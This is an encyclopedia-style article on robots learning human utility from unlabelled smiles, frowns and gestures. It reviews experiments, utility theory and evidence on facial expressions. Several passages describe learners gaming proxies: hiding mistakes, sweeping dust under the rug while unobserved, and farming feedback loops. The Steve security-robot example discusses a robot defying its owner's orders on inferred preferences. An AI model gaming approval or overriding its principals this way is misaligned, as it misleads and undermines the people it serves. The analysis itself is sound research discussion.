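# Learning human utility from unlabelled facial and gestural reactions

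## The problem of learning from reactions that nobody has labelled

Learning from unlabelled reactions is a problem in machine learning and human–robot interaction. An artificial system acts near a person, observes the person's smiles, frowns, nods and other gestures, and has to work out from them what is good for that person without being told what any of the reactions means. Experiments in which a machine learns from its user's facial expressions go back at least to 2007. *A social learning formalism for learners* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2014) later formalised the wider problem of how a machine can use strongly ambiguous behaviour to find out what someone wants. The literature usually calls the machine the learner and the person the teacher, though a person who winces at a robot may not intend to teach it anything.

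A household robot tidies a living room while its owner sits on the sofa. The owner smiles when it puts some books on a shelf, frowns when it sweeps a half-finished jigsaw into its box, nods when it hangs up a coat, and looks away when it carries the cups to the kitchen. A human guest would have a fair idea of what these reactions meant, but the robot has only video of a face and a record of its own movements, and each reaction fits several explanations. The owner may have smiled at a message on a phone, or smiled to be kind after the robot shelved the books in the wrong order. The owner may have looked away out of trust or because of a noise in the street. The robot needs to know the owner's utility, meaning how good each action is for the owner in the situation at hand, which no sensor measures.

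Real data of this kind are about as ambiguous as the example suggests. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 39 interactions with 49 people. The robot made 43 errors, and people reacted to all but one of them, so reactions do carry information about errors. But the most common reaction to an error was a smile. People smiled at 60% of the errors, and they also smiled outside the errors in 62% of the interactions. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts errors and the second counts interactions. Companions, passers-by and phones also prompted smiles. Grimaces were more informative, because they accompanied 21% of errors and never appeared outside them.

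The example raises three questions.

The robot has to work out which reactions track what is good for the owner. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. The record alone does not even show whether the owner smiles at things they like or things they hate. An owner who likes shelved books and smiles at what they like would produce the same video as an owner who hates shelved books and smiles at what they hate. People who smile at what they hate are presumably rare, but the robot cannot know that unless someone builds it in or the robot learns it elsewhere.

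A robot may struggle to tell kinds of reaction apart by itself, because a consoling smile and a delighted one can look much alike on camera and nobody has labelled which is which. A kind of reaction that the learner has to infer without labels is called a latent category. Cederborg and Oudeyer describe a person who presses a reward button to cheer up a robot that has failed many times. They note that identifying and ignoring those presses would by itself be a big improvement on counting them as successes.

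The robot might settle on the wrong signal by, for example, counting smiles and trying to raise the count. The count is then a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for utility. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) lists ways a learner could earn approval while doing no good, such as concealing a mistake or secretly making a mess in order to clean it up. If the robot sweeps dust under the rug, an owner who sees only the bare floor may well smile.

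### Actions, policies and rewards

Most work on the problem borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and error. At each step the learner observes the situation, or state, and takes an action, such as lifting a book. It then receives a reward, which is a number that scores the step. Its policy is the rule that picks actions: in this state, take that action, or take it with such-and-such a probability. Learning means changing the policy so that the expected total of the rewards goes up. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total from time t onwards is

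R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

so that at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that lies two steps ahead adds 8.1.

In a simulated maze, a programmer can write the rewards down. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) gave their learner a reward of −0.01 for each step and 1 at the goal. In a living room, nobody has written the rewards down, so Cui and colleagues change one part of the standard set-up. The states and actions stay the same, but the reward function belongs to the person and is hidden from the learner. The learner sees only the person's reactions, and the probability of each reaction depends on what has happened and on the hidden reward function.

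Reactions also come late. In the coffee study, people took 19 seconds on average to react after an error became recognisable, though the delay varied very widely. A tidying robot can move several objects in that time. Arakawa and colleagues found that human feedback could harm learning when the algorithm treated late feedback as immediate.

### Four sources of labels

A label is outside information about what a reaction means. A learner can get labels from four sources, which differ in who does the labelling and what the learner can conclude from the label.

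Trained observers can code the reactions by watching recordings and marking which parts of the face moved, or which emotion they think the face shows. Software can then learn to do the same. The percentages for smiles and grimaces in Stiber and colleagues' work come from two coders who went through the video and agreed on their annotations. These codes describe the reaction, but they don't establish whether the robot did well, because even a correctly coded smile can have several meanings.

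During training, each reaction can be paired with a known reward. Cui and colleagues tied their participants' pay to the earnings of a simulated taxi, so they could match each stretch of facial video with a number, and then trained a neural network to predict the number from the face. In other studies, the label comes from the person. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had 561 participants train an agent to play a video game, and used the trainers' facial expressions to predict whether their feedback was positive or negative. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) used 240 videos of 40 people talking with a social robot that made scripted mistakes, and took the users' own feedback as the ground truth for whether a mistake had led to a miscommunication. A label taken from the script would miss cases where the user did not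 mind the robot's interruption.

Designers can also fix the meaning in advance. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), a survey, describes work that assigned 1 to "happy" and 0 or −1 to "sadness". "Smiles minus frowns" is the simplest rule of this type. Such a rule needs no data beyond what it takes to detect a smile, but it relies on an assumption about people that its designer may never have examined. Cederborg points to experiments showing that people do not press "good" and "bad" buttons in the way assumed when a learner maximises "good" presses minus "bad" ones. He argues that smiles and frowns are not guaranteed to work like the buttons, so each kind of signal needs its own investigation.

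The last source is a task whose right answer the learner already knows. Cederborg and Oudeyer describe a learner that watches a person demonstrate things and sometimes fail. The learner first masters one simple task from many demonstrations. Now that it knows what success looks like, it goes back over its records to identify the failed attempts and search for expressions that tended to accompany them. It then uses those expressions to sort good attempts from bad in a harder task, where demonstrations are scarce or often go wrong.

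The household robot could do something similar. Suppose the owner has repeatedly and clearly shown it that dirty cups go in the dishwasher. Each time it later misplaces a cup, it sees how this owner looks when something has gone wrong. The cups then serve as an anchor, a case of known meaning that the robot can use to interpret the owner's reaction to the jigsaw. No experimenter has to score the owner's face, but the method assumes that the owner reacts to a misplaced cup and a ruined jigsaw in recognisably similar ways.

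### How unlabelled is "unlabelled"?

Few systems use no labels at all, so the more useful question is which labels an approach removes. Some labels are built into the tools. Arakawa and colleagues built a demonstration in which a camera records the user's face and the user presses no buttons, but their system depends on a classifier trained to recognise expressions and a rule that turns its output into positive or negative feedback. Cui and colleagues need no explicit feedback from the person at any stage. They do need the known reward, and their software describes faces in "action units", a vocabulary of muscle movements that human experts devised.

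Other researchers have used very little explicit feedback. In *Face valuing* (2016), Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton had a learner relate its user's expressions to expected future reward, with some manual negative feedback as supervision. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) goes furthest, giving the learner a set of feedback signals but no reward, and using assumptions in place of labels. One assumption is that random actions earn little reward. If a robot that moved objects at random would mostly annoy its owner, then most of the reactions it collected while doing so would be bad, which would let the learner distinguish bad reactions from good ones.

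| Approach | What ties reactions to good and bad | What it does without |
|---|---|---|
| Arakawa and colleagues | An expression classifier and a designer's fixed rule | Button presses |
| Li and colleagues | Trainers' own positive and negative feedback | A fixed rule for each expression |
| *Face valuing* | Some manual negative feedback | Constant scoring by the user |
| Cui and colleagues | A known task reward during training | Explicit feedback from the person |
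| Cederborg and Oudeyer | A task learned through some other channel | A score for each reaction |
| *Interaction-Grounded Learning* | Assumptions about feedback, action and reward | All four sources of labels |

Having to collect labels in a laboratory would be less of a problem if the same labels worked for everyone, but there is little evidence on whether they do. The models in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) coped with varied interactions by the same individual, but the researchers did not evaluate them on entirely new people. In a preliminary test by Cui and colleagues with ten new observers, the learner did better than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. That is encouraging, but beating a random policy is a weak test, and a robot that ships to thousands of homes will meet many owners whose faces resemble nobody's in the training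 set.

### Where the problem comes from

Cederborg gives three reasons why designers often cannot write down what a robot should achieve instead of having it learn from faces. Designers ship one system to many people with different preferences, they do not foresee every situation, and even a familiar task is hard to express as a function of inputs and outputs. On the last point, Cederborg and Oudeyer add that a robot can use a reward only if someone has specified it in variables available to the robot. "No objects on the floor" is fairly easy to compute from a depth camera, but a robot with that reward will clear away the jigsaw if it is on the floor.

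People do not use a button marked "good" as a score, so adding one does not fully solve the problem of unlabelled reactions. In one experiment that Cederborg reviews, the learner moved to a bad location and then made a series of good moves back to where it started, and people tended to give more positive than negative feedback over the whole loop. A learner that maximised its total feedback could therefore gain by repeating the loop. People also press the reward button to encourage a robot that is doing badly, though they do so less when researchers give them a separate button for encouragement. Li and colleagues note that people give plenty of feedback early in training and very little later, so a learner that maximised button presses could gain by learning slowly.

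Demonstrations also need interpreting. Someone who throws a basketball at a hoop and misses has not shown that missing is the goal. A small robot that copies an adult's clapping has to choose between matching the height of the hands and matching the angle of the arms. Cederborg adds the example of someone who eats candy in front of the television. A robot that responds by finding a more effective way to damage teeth has understood the consequences of the behaviour but not what the person wanted.

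Cederborg and Oudeyer concluded that written rewards, demonstrations and button presses belong in the same class as facial expressions, hand gestures, eye gaze, tone of voice and recordings of brain activity. They call all of these information sources. The learner keeps competing hypotheses about how each source relates to what the person wants and revises them as it learns, so a source it can already interpret fairly well can help it interpret another. Since button presses also have to be interpreted, facial expressions are no longer a poor substitute for them.

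If no signal counts as the score, success must be defined another way. Cederborg and Oudeyer use the person's informed preferences, roughly what the person would want if they knew and understood everything they consider relevant. By that standard, an owner's delight at a clean flat does not prove that the robot did well, because the cleaning may have disturbed the neighbours without the owner knowing.

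## What counts as a person's utility

An owner's smile might track their pleasure at the moment, their approval of what they saw, the preference their choices reveal, or their informed preference. Suppose a robot vacuum clears the living-room floor but sucks up a jigsaw piece, and the owner comes home unaware of this. They feel relief at the bare floor, which is pleasure at the moment. They judge that the robot has done well, which is approval of what they saw. They tell it to do the same tomorrow, and that choice reveals a preference. If they had known about the jigsaw piece, they would have wanted the robot to leave the floor alone, and that is their informed preference.

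The four would usually agree, so a learner that pursues the wrong one will look successful until it meets a case where they differ.

### Pleasure and choice

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, distinguish two meanings of "utility". Experienced utility is how pleasant or painful an experience is, which is how the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the word in 1789. Decision utility is the weight that an outcome carries in a decision, and economists infer it from what people choose. Modern economics mostly uses decision utility, for two reasons that Kahneman and colleagues reject: that nobody can observe or measure pleasure, and that nobody needs to, because rational people who want pleasure will choose whatever gives them most of it.

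Their counterexample is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. His gasp shows a difference between the toasters that his choices don't, so a robot watching him would learn more from his reactions than from a complete record of which toaster he used.

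Outsiders can sometimes estimate this kind of utility quite well. In a hospital study that Kahneman and colleagues report, an observer sat in on 53 colonoscopies and estimated each patient's discomfort every 60 seconds. A score computed from those estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. Kahneman and colleagues also list measurements of subtle facial expressions among the indicators that can supplement people's reports of pleasure, but note that the various measures correlate imperfectly.

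People with ordinary memories also make choices that bring them more pain. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 69% of the participants chose to repeat the longer one.

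Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by separating instant utility, which is the pleasure or pain of a moment, from remembered utility, which is how a person later evaluates the whole episode. Remembered utility roughly follows the average of the most intense moment and the last one, and how long the episode lasted makes almost no difference. For 21 participants, pain fell noticeably as the water warmed. On a scale from 0 to 14, they reported an average of 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. If the reading at 60 seconds was also the peak, then the averages are

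short trial: (8.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 8.5

long trial: (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45

so the long trial should leave the better memory. Of these 21 people, 17 chose to repeat it. Among the 11 whose pain did not fall much, only five did. Choices can therefore track the memory of pleasure and pain when the memory is wrong about the experience.

To call such a choice a mistake, one needs a rule for adding up moments. Kahneman and colleagues derive one from three axioms. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience leaves its total utility unchanged. Making any moment better never lowers the total. Replacing one stretch with a better one raises the total, whatever comes before or after it. These axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by

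U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and assigns 0 to a neutral moment. If v leaves the numbers as they are, ten minutes at +3 followed by twenty minutes at −1 come to 30 − 20 = 10, and the order of the two stretches makes no difference. A reinforcement learner with a discount factor below 1 would care about the order. Kahneman and colleagues object that discounting favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term costs. A robot that discounted its owner's pleasure would be too quick to bring the sweets.

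Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with the axioms' assumptions that stretches of experience are separable and that their timing is irrelevant. *Back to Kahneman* argues that the theory needs a measure that captures everything relevant about each moment, and episodes that are fully independent of one another, which may be hard to find. For example, the pleasure of placing the last piece of a jigsaw depends on all the evenings spent on the rest of it. Kahneman and colleagues accept that outcomes interact in this way, but reply that the measure of instant utility must already include the effects of whatever came earlier. This preserves the mathematics but makes instant utility much harder to measure, and a robot would have to measure it with a camera.

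None of this shows that a robot should maximise pleasure. Kahneman and colleagues apply their analysis only where a separate value judgement has already made pleasure a relevant criterion. Maximising what people choose is also problematic, because the cold-water participants chose extra pain and Cederborg's candy-eater made a choice that damaged their teeth.

### Dust under the rug

A person can approve of what a robot does without enjoying it. An owner on a diet who told the robot to hide the biscuits may approve when it does so but get no pleasure from it. Approval is a judgement about what the robot did, and people can only judge what they have noticed.

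Cederborg and Oudeyer include this limit in their mathematics. In their simplest setting, a person's utility function u*(s, a) assigns a number to each action a in each state of the world s. When they allow for a person who cannot see everything, they add the person's own picture of the world, w, to make the function u*(w, s, a). A robot's owner may dislike dust, the sight of it, or both. When the robot sweeps dust under the rug, w changes to a clean room, but s still contains the dust. If the owner wanted a clean flat, the robot has failed but will probably still earn approval. If the owner wanted the flat to look presentable before guests arrived, the robot has done the job, and the dust may be irrelevant.

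The owner's smile might look the same in both cases. The robot can find out which case it is in by waiting to lift the rug until the owner is watching. Cederborg and Oudeyer contrast this with a robot that maximises the score from a reward button, which would sweep while the owner was out of the room.

### Informed preferences, step by step

Cederborg and Oudeyer's definition of informed preferences starts from one choice that the learner faces, such as whether to lift the rug. The person is unaware of many things that bear on this choice. A piece of knowledge is relevant if the person would consider it relevant on becoming aware of it, and Σ is the set of all such pieces. Σ can contain facts, such as what is in a box, long-term consequences, strategies the person never thought of, and concepts the person does not yet understand. Because relevance depends on the person's own standards, the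 dust belongs in Σ for the owner who wants a clean flat, but may not for the owner who is expecting guests.

The informed version of the person is who they would be if they acquired everything in Σ. If this version has an opinion about which of the available actions would be best for the actual, uninformed person, that opinion is the person's informed preference, and it is a ranking of actions. The informed version also decides what counts as one action, for example whether to judge each movement of the robot's arm or the tidying as a whole.

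Cederborg and Oudeyer apply this to a security robot. Its owner, Steve, expects Bill to break into his building and wants revenge by getting a video he can show to the police. A masked thief, clearly much taller than Bill, drives a truck through a door and starts loading it. The robot has information about its own high price, so it hides, sets off the alarm and streams video to Steve. Steve orders it to get a picture of Bill's face, gives it a huge negative score when he sees that it is hiding, and then orders it to move forward, which would bring it into the thief's view.

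Steve's displeasure, disapproval and commands all count in favour of the robot moving forward. But the thief is not Bill, further video would be useless, and the thief would take the robot on seeing it. If Steve would consider these facts relevant, and nothing else would change his mind, he has an informed preference for the robot to stay hidden. The robot cannot be certain of this. Cederborg and Oudeyer claim only that this is in principle an empirical question, and that a robot can guess the answer better than chance.

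The informed version of a person has to judge what is best for the uninformed one, as a variant of the story shows. Suppose Steve will never discover that the thief was not Bill unless the robot moves, and that finding this out may matter more to him than the price of the robot. An informed Steve already knows it, so in the same situation he would want the robot to stay hidden and save him the money. But if he were thinking of the actual Steve, he might tell the robot to move. The rule "do what Steve would want if he were informed" is therefore slightly wrong, because it ignores the actual Steve's need to learn things.

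### The neighbours, and whose good is at stake

The owner whose cleaning robot disturbed the neighbours is delighted with the flat but would not have liked how the robot cleaned it. One possible reason is that the owner expects complaints, in which case the noise is bad for the owner. Another is that the owner simply cares about the neighbours, who may be too polite ever to complain. In that case the owner would still want the robot to clean quietly, but it is less obvious that quiet cleaning is better *for the owner*.

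Sobel criticises a model of well-being in which preferences that come from morality, patriotism or team spirit are tied as closely to a person's well-being as self-serving ones. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011) sets out an awkward consequence of this kind of model. If whatever informed people most want is by definition best for them, then every voluntary, informed act is in the person's own interest, and nobody can knowingly sacrifice their own good for someone else's.

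Cederborg and Oudeyer write both of what a person would want the learner to do and of what would be best for the person, without separating the two ideas. If quiet cleaning took an hour longer and kept the owner out of the living room, a robot that served only the owner's welfare would clean noisily, even though the informed owner would want it to clean quietly. The neighbours example makes better sense if utility is what the informed person would want, because the informed version decides what to have done on the actual person's behalf and may take other people into account. That reading also fits Steve, whose need for information counts because an informed Steve would care about it.

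### Is there a utility function to find?

In their simplest setting, Cederborg and Oudeyer assume that the person has access to u*, and they score the learner by its expected utility, E[u*(s, π(s))]. This is the average utility of the actions its policy π picks across the states it might meet. Suppose a robot always clears the floor. Clearing is worth 1 in the four rooms out of five that have no jigsaw, and −6 in the fifth, which has one. The robot's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−6) = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 it would score by doing nothing.

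There may be no such function in anyone's head. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people considered descriptions of painful episodes like the two cold-water trials. People almost always preferred a short episode when they compared it directly with a long one, but when they judged a series of episodes one at a time, most followed the peak-and-end pattern and so implicitly favoured the long one. If the ranking depends on how someone asks for it, it is unclear which single number each episode should have.

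Cederborg and Oudeyer remove their own simplifying assumptions in seven steps, and the last step drops the assumption that the person has a utility function u* in their head. This changes little for the learner, because it never had access to the output of u* and can still use a utility function in its own model of the person. Success is then judged by the person's informed preferences. These require less than u* did, since an informed person only has to rank the actions available in a given situation. But a ranking does not show how much better one action is than another. It can establish that clearing a bare floor is better than doing nothing and that clearing away a jigsaw is worse, but not whether four tidy floors make up for one ruined puzzle. The learner has to estimate the sizes of these differences from its own model, and it may get them wrong.

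The cold-water experiment also shows that information alone may not be enough. Most participants could correctly answer a question about how long the two trials had lasted, but they did not use this fact when they chose. An informed version of a person therefore has to use the relevant facts as well as know them.

### Would the informed self still be the same person?

Many philosophers think a person's good is whatever they would want if they were fully informed. Part of the appeal of this view is that it connects a person's good to their own motives. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) points out that without such a connection, it would be unclear why someone should take an interest in their own good. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the ends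 of the person who lives it.

Full information may break the connection that made the view attractive. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable, partly because the limitations full information removes help shape people's capacity to value things as they do. Someone who knew from the inside every life they could have led might not care about jigsaws at all, and it is unclear why an owner who does care should defer to that person.

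Cederborg and Oudeyer have a partial reply, because their informed version of a person knows only what the person would consider relevant to one choice. To judge the sweeping, the owner has to learn that there is dust under the rug, and learning this plainly doesn't make them a different person. The reply is less convincing when Σ contains concepts that could change what someone cares about. Cederborg and Oudeyer consider the possibility that Steve would give up on revenge if he understood the cognitive science of why he wants it. The actual Steve bought the robot to get revenge, and he might regard this better-informed Steve as a stranger.

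They answer that a robot can't test most hypotheses of this kind. They compare them to the possibility that the robot will crush a butterfly that would otherwise have distracted Steve while he was driving and killed him. Any robot faces such possibilities, whatever its goal, and should concentrate on the hypotheses it can test. This is sensible advice for the robot, but it doesn't change the definition. If an enlightened Steve would call off the revenge, the definition still counts that as the right answer, even if the robot could never work it out.

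Another defence is to treat the informed self as a tool for estimating a person's good, not as a definition of it. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* uses this distinction to separate the philosophers' theories from Yudkowsky's proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky proposes asking what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. An estimate can be useful even if the self behind it is somewhat strange. Cederborg and Oudeyer change the person much less than Yudkowsky does, but they use the informed version to define success, so they cannot fully rely on this defence.

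### Success without a score

No instrument can directly measure an informed preference, so an experimenter cannot give a learner a score that is guaranteed to represent its success, which is a serious drawback. Any number an experiment reports, such as the simulated taxi's earnings in Cui and colleagues' study, is a proxy for what the person would want if informed.

Cederborg and Oudeyer reply that even with a precise criterion, someone still has to judge whether it measures the right thing. A robot whose task is to minimise dust gets a perfect score if it burns the building down. A person has to decide whether minimal dust was the right measure, since the robot will never do this itself. They also argue that success can be more or less visible. Researchers can pick experiments in which it is fairly clear what an informed person would want, and a learner can prefer situations in which the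 person sees what it is doing. This seems right for a misplaced cup but doubtful for Steve's revenge, where even careful observers might disagree about what he would want.

### What the owner's smile would mean

A robot that pursued its owner's pleasure could treat a smile as a nearly direct measure of it, and a smile at a joke on the phone would count as much as a smile at the shelved books. The robot would need many such measurements, because total utility depends on how long each feeling lasts. A robot that pursued its owner's approval would have to know what the owner was looking at, because a smile at the phone would be useless to it.

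A robot that pursued the owner's choices would use a smile only to predict what the owner will ask for next time, and it could check the prediction against later requests. If the peak-and-end pattern carries over to housework, a smile at the end of the job would predict those requests better than how long the owner had been smiling. It is quite uncertain whether the pattern does carry over, because the experiments involved short episodes in which people were passive.

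A robot that pursued informed preferences would have to estimate what the owner knew when they smiled. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that a learner could learn more from a piece of feedback the better informed it estimates the person to be. It would then learn much more from the smile of an owner who had watched the dust go under the rug than from the smile of one who came home an hour later.

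## What faces and gestures reveal about what a person wants

A smile can be useful to a robot without being a sure sign of anything. It only has to be more common when the robot has done well than when it has done badly. Take an invented owner who smiles after 50% of good outcomes and 30% of bad ones. The first percentage divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of a smile, and it measures how strongly a smile favours "good" over "bad". The robot starts with some odds that the outcome was good and multiplies them by this ratio:

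odds after the smile = odds before × P(smile | good) / P(smile | bad)

Here P(smile | good) is the probability of a smile given a good outcome. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for good and bad, the odds of a good outcome are 1 to 1. A smile raises them to 5 to 3, or a probability of 62.5%. This owner keeps a straight face after 50% of good outcomes and 70% of bad ones, so seeing one instead lowers the probability from 50% to about 42%.

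A single smile of this kind is rarely enough for a robot to tell whether it has done well. A robot that was 90% sure it had done well becomes about 94% sure, and one that was 10% sure becomes about 16% sure.

Suppose the robot shelves the books the same way three times, and the owner smiles each time. If the smiles are independent, meaning that only the owner's opinion of the shelving connects them, the robot can multiply the three ratios to get (5/3)³, or about 4.6. This raises the probability from 50% to about 82%.

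Smiles on the same evening are unlikely to be independent, because they may all come from a good mood. Suppose the owner is in a good mood on half of all evenings, and on those evenings smiles at 75% of good outcomes and 55% of bad ones. On other evenings the figures are 25% and 5%. The averages are still 50% and 30%, but three smiles in one evening are partly evidence of a good mood, so the probability rises only to about 72%. A robot that could recognise the mood would do better. When the owner is not in a good mood, a single smile has a likelihood ratio of 5, slightly stronger evidence than three independent smiles in the original example.

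### How often faces match emotions

Psychologists have mostly studied how faces relate to emotions, which are not the same as what a person wants. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed this research for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They tested the common belief that each emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger, from which an observer can read the emotion. For this to work, the expression has to be reliable, which means that it appears often when the person has the emotion. It also has to be specific, which means that it rarely appears when the person does not. Together, these two properties give the likelihood ratio:

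likelihood ratio = reliability / (1 − specificity)

Barrett and colleagues count a reliability of 70% to 90% as strong support for the common belief, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

People make the face expected for an emotion more often than chance would predict, but not very often. Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected face appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 when they counted only complete expressions, and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The reported intensity of the emotion correlated at 0.30 with the intensity of the expected expression. The links were strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

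Most studies do not report how often the same face appears without the emotion, so readers cannot calculate the likelihood ratio. A reliability of 22% is compatible with almost any ratio. If someone scowls in 22% of angry episodes and 2% of other episodes, the ratio is 11 and a scowl is strong evidence of anger. If they also scowl in 22% of other episodes, perhaps because they scowl when they concentrate, the ratio is 1 and a scowl is no evidence of anger.

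People grimaced at only 21% of the coffee-making robot's errors, which is weak reliability by Barrett and colleagues' standard, but nobody grimaced outside an error. This may be partly due to the small number of interactions. Still, a robot that ignored grimaces because they were unreliable would lose some of its best evidence of errors.

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a comment on Durán and Fernández-Dols's work, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It reports that the link between emotions and the predicted facial signals is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than about three quarters of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology. It also objects that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement, and argues that a fuller set of studies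 would have made the link look stronger.

Much of this disagreement is about which standard to use. If an emotion and an expression each occur in half of cases and correlate at 0.30, the expression appears in 65% of the cases with the emotion and 35% of the cases without it. This is a big difference by the standards of social psychology, but someone who inferred the emotion from the expression would be wrong about one time in three. A robot that sees hundreds of reactions could do quite well with a signal of this strength, as long as the misleading reactions do not share a cause.

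To test whether a face shows an emotion, researchers also need another measure of what the person felt, and Barrett and colleagues argue that no objective measure exists. When people are angry, for example, their skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore usually ask people how they feel, or assume that something like a snake has frightened them. Errors in these measures could make faces look less informative than they are. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* lists measurement error, cultural differences and people's efforts to control their emotions among the explanations available to those who believe in typical expressions.

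A household robot needs to know that its owner dislikes something but, unlike a psychologist, doesn't need to know whether the dislike is anger or sadness. Barrett and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which babies scowled when a cookie went out of reach. The researchers took this for anger, but members of the same team later concluded that such faces reflect unpleasantness and distress more generally. That is a problem for a theory of anger, but a robot that had moved the cookie would still have learned from the scowl that the baby disliked the change.

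The robot also has to work out what the emotion is about. An owner who scowls while the robot sweeps up a jigsaw may be angry about an email. Even a robot that recognised anger perfectly would not know from the scowl whether to leave the jigsaw alone.

### Smiling at people

Smiles are harder to interpret than scowls, because people smile at each other whether or not anything good has happened. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, observed 1,793 balls at a bowling alley. Bowlers often smiled when looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second study, of 166 balls, they rarely smiled while facing the pins but often smiled when facing their friends. All About Psychology's *The Psychology of Smiling* reports that 4% of bowlers smiled after a strike or spare while still facing the pins, and 42% smiled once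 they had turned round. The score was the same at both moments, so it cannot explain the increase. A robot that used only the bowlers' expressions while they faced the pins would infer that they hardly care about strikes.

Kraut and Johnston found a similar pattern among 663 pedestrians, who were much more likely to smile when they were talking but only slightly more likely to smile when the weather was nice. In a sample of 3,726 faces, however, hockey fans smiled both when they were socially involved and after events that favoured their team. Good outcomes can therefore produce smiles, at least in a crowd. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut writes that other researchers have replicated the work several times.

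Evidence from Olympic medal ceremonies weakens the explanation that the bowlers simply became happier when they turned to their friends. *Are smiles a sign of happiness?* describes a study in which gold medallists later reported being about as happy when they were interacting with others as when they were not, such as during the national anthem. If their memories were accurate, they were sometimes happy without smiling.

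A Duchenne smile, in which the cheeks rise and the corners of the eyes wrinkle, is not a reliable sign of happiness, although many people regard it as a spontaneous one. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile in one study, and 25 of 119 did in the other. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighter's reported happiness did. People can also produce a Duchenne smile on purpose when they are not happy.

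People smile even at outcomes they dislike. Hoque and Picard (2011), in *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, had 27 graduate students fill in a web form designed to go wrong. It rejected their answers and displayed a timer, along with a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The students then had to solve nearly impossible CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and explain to a camera why they had been so slow. They reported significant frustration, but close to 90% of them smiled while frustrated.

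Hoque and Picard also asked 15 office workers to describe a frustrating experience and encouraged them to show frustration. Close to 90% of them did not smile. A robot trained on these acted faces would have taken the students' smiles as a sign that the form was working well.

The students also smiled in the pleasant part of the experiment, when they watched a video of a laughing baby and told the camera a funny story. Since almost everyone smiled both when frustrated and when delighted, the likelihood ratio of a smile was close to 1. A few students' smiles clearly differed in strength between the two states, so an algorithm might be able to tell some of these smiles apart.

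It is unclear how far the 90% figure applies to other people, because the students all came from MIT and 22 of the 27 were men. Hoque and Picard suggest that the students may have smiled to cope with the frustration or to be polite to colleagues, although each student was alone in the room.

Acted faces can also mislead researchers about how well people recognise emotion. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, argue that researchers have confused three questions: how people produce expressions, how accurately observers infer the emotions behind them, and how observers respond to an expression's appearance whatever the person feels. A hundred observers might agree that a posed smile looks happy, but this would not show that they, or a robot that has learned to match their judgements, could recognise happiness.

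### Do faces express feelings or send messages?

On the traditional view, an emotion produces a typical facial expression, which people may then hide or adapt to the people around them. On this view, a bowler who gets a strike is pleased, and the presence of friends affects how much of the pleasure shows. *A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays* (Young, 2018) describes a rival view, that facial displays are tools for influencing other people. This easily explains why the bowler smiles at friends and not at the pins, because only the friends can be influenced.

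People also smile when they are alone, which seems to count against the social view. Fridlund (1991) proposes that solitary people may still be interacting with someone in their minds. This could explain why Hoque and Picard's students smiled in an empty room, especially as they were talking to a camera. But almost anyone might have an imagined audience, so this explanation makes the social view harder to test.

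Schuetzwohl and Reisenzein write in *The facial expression of surprise* that the presence of other people seems to draw out smiles as strongly as a person's emotional state does. Both influences could be at work, and a robot does not have to decide which theory is right, but it does have to account for company by comparing smiles after good and bad outcomes when other people are present. Otherwise, a robot that tidies a home might conclude that it tidies best when there are guests, because people smile more then.

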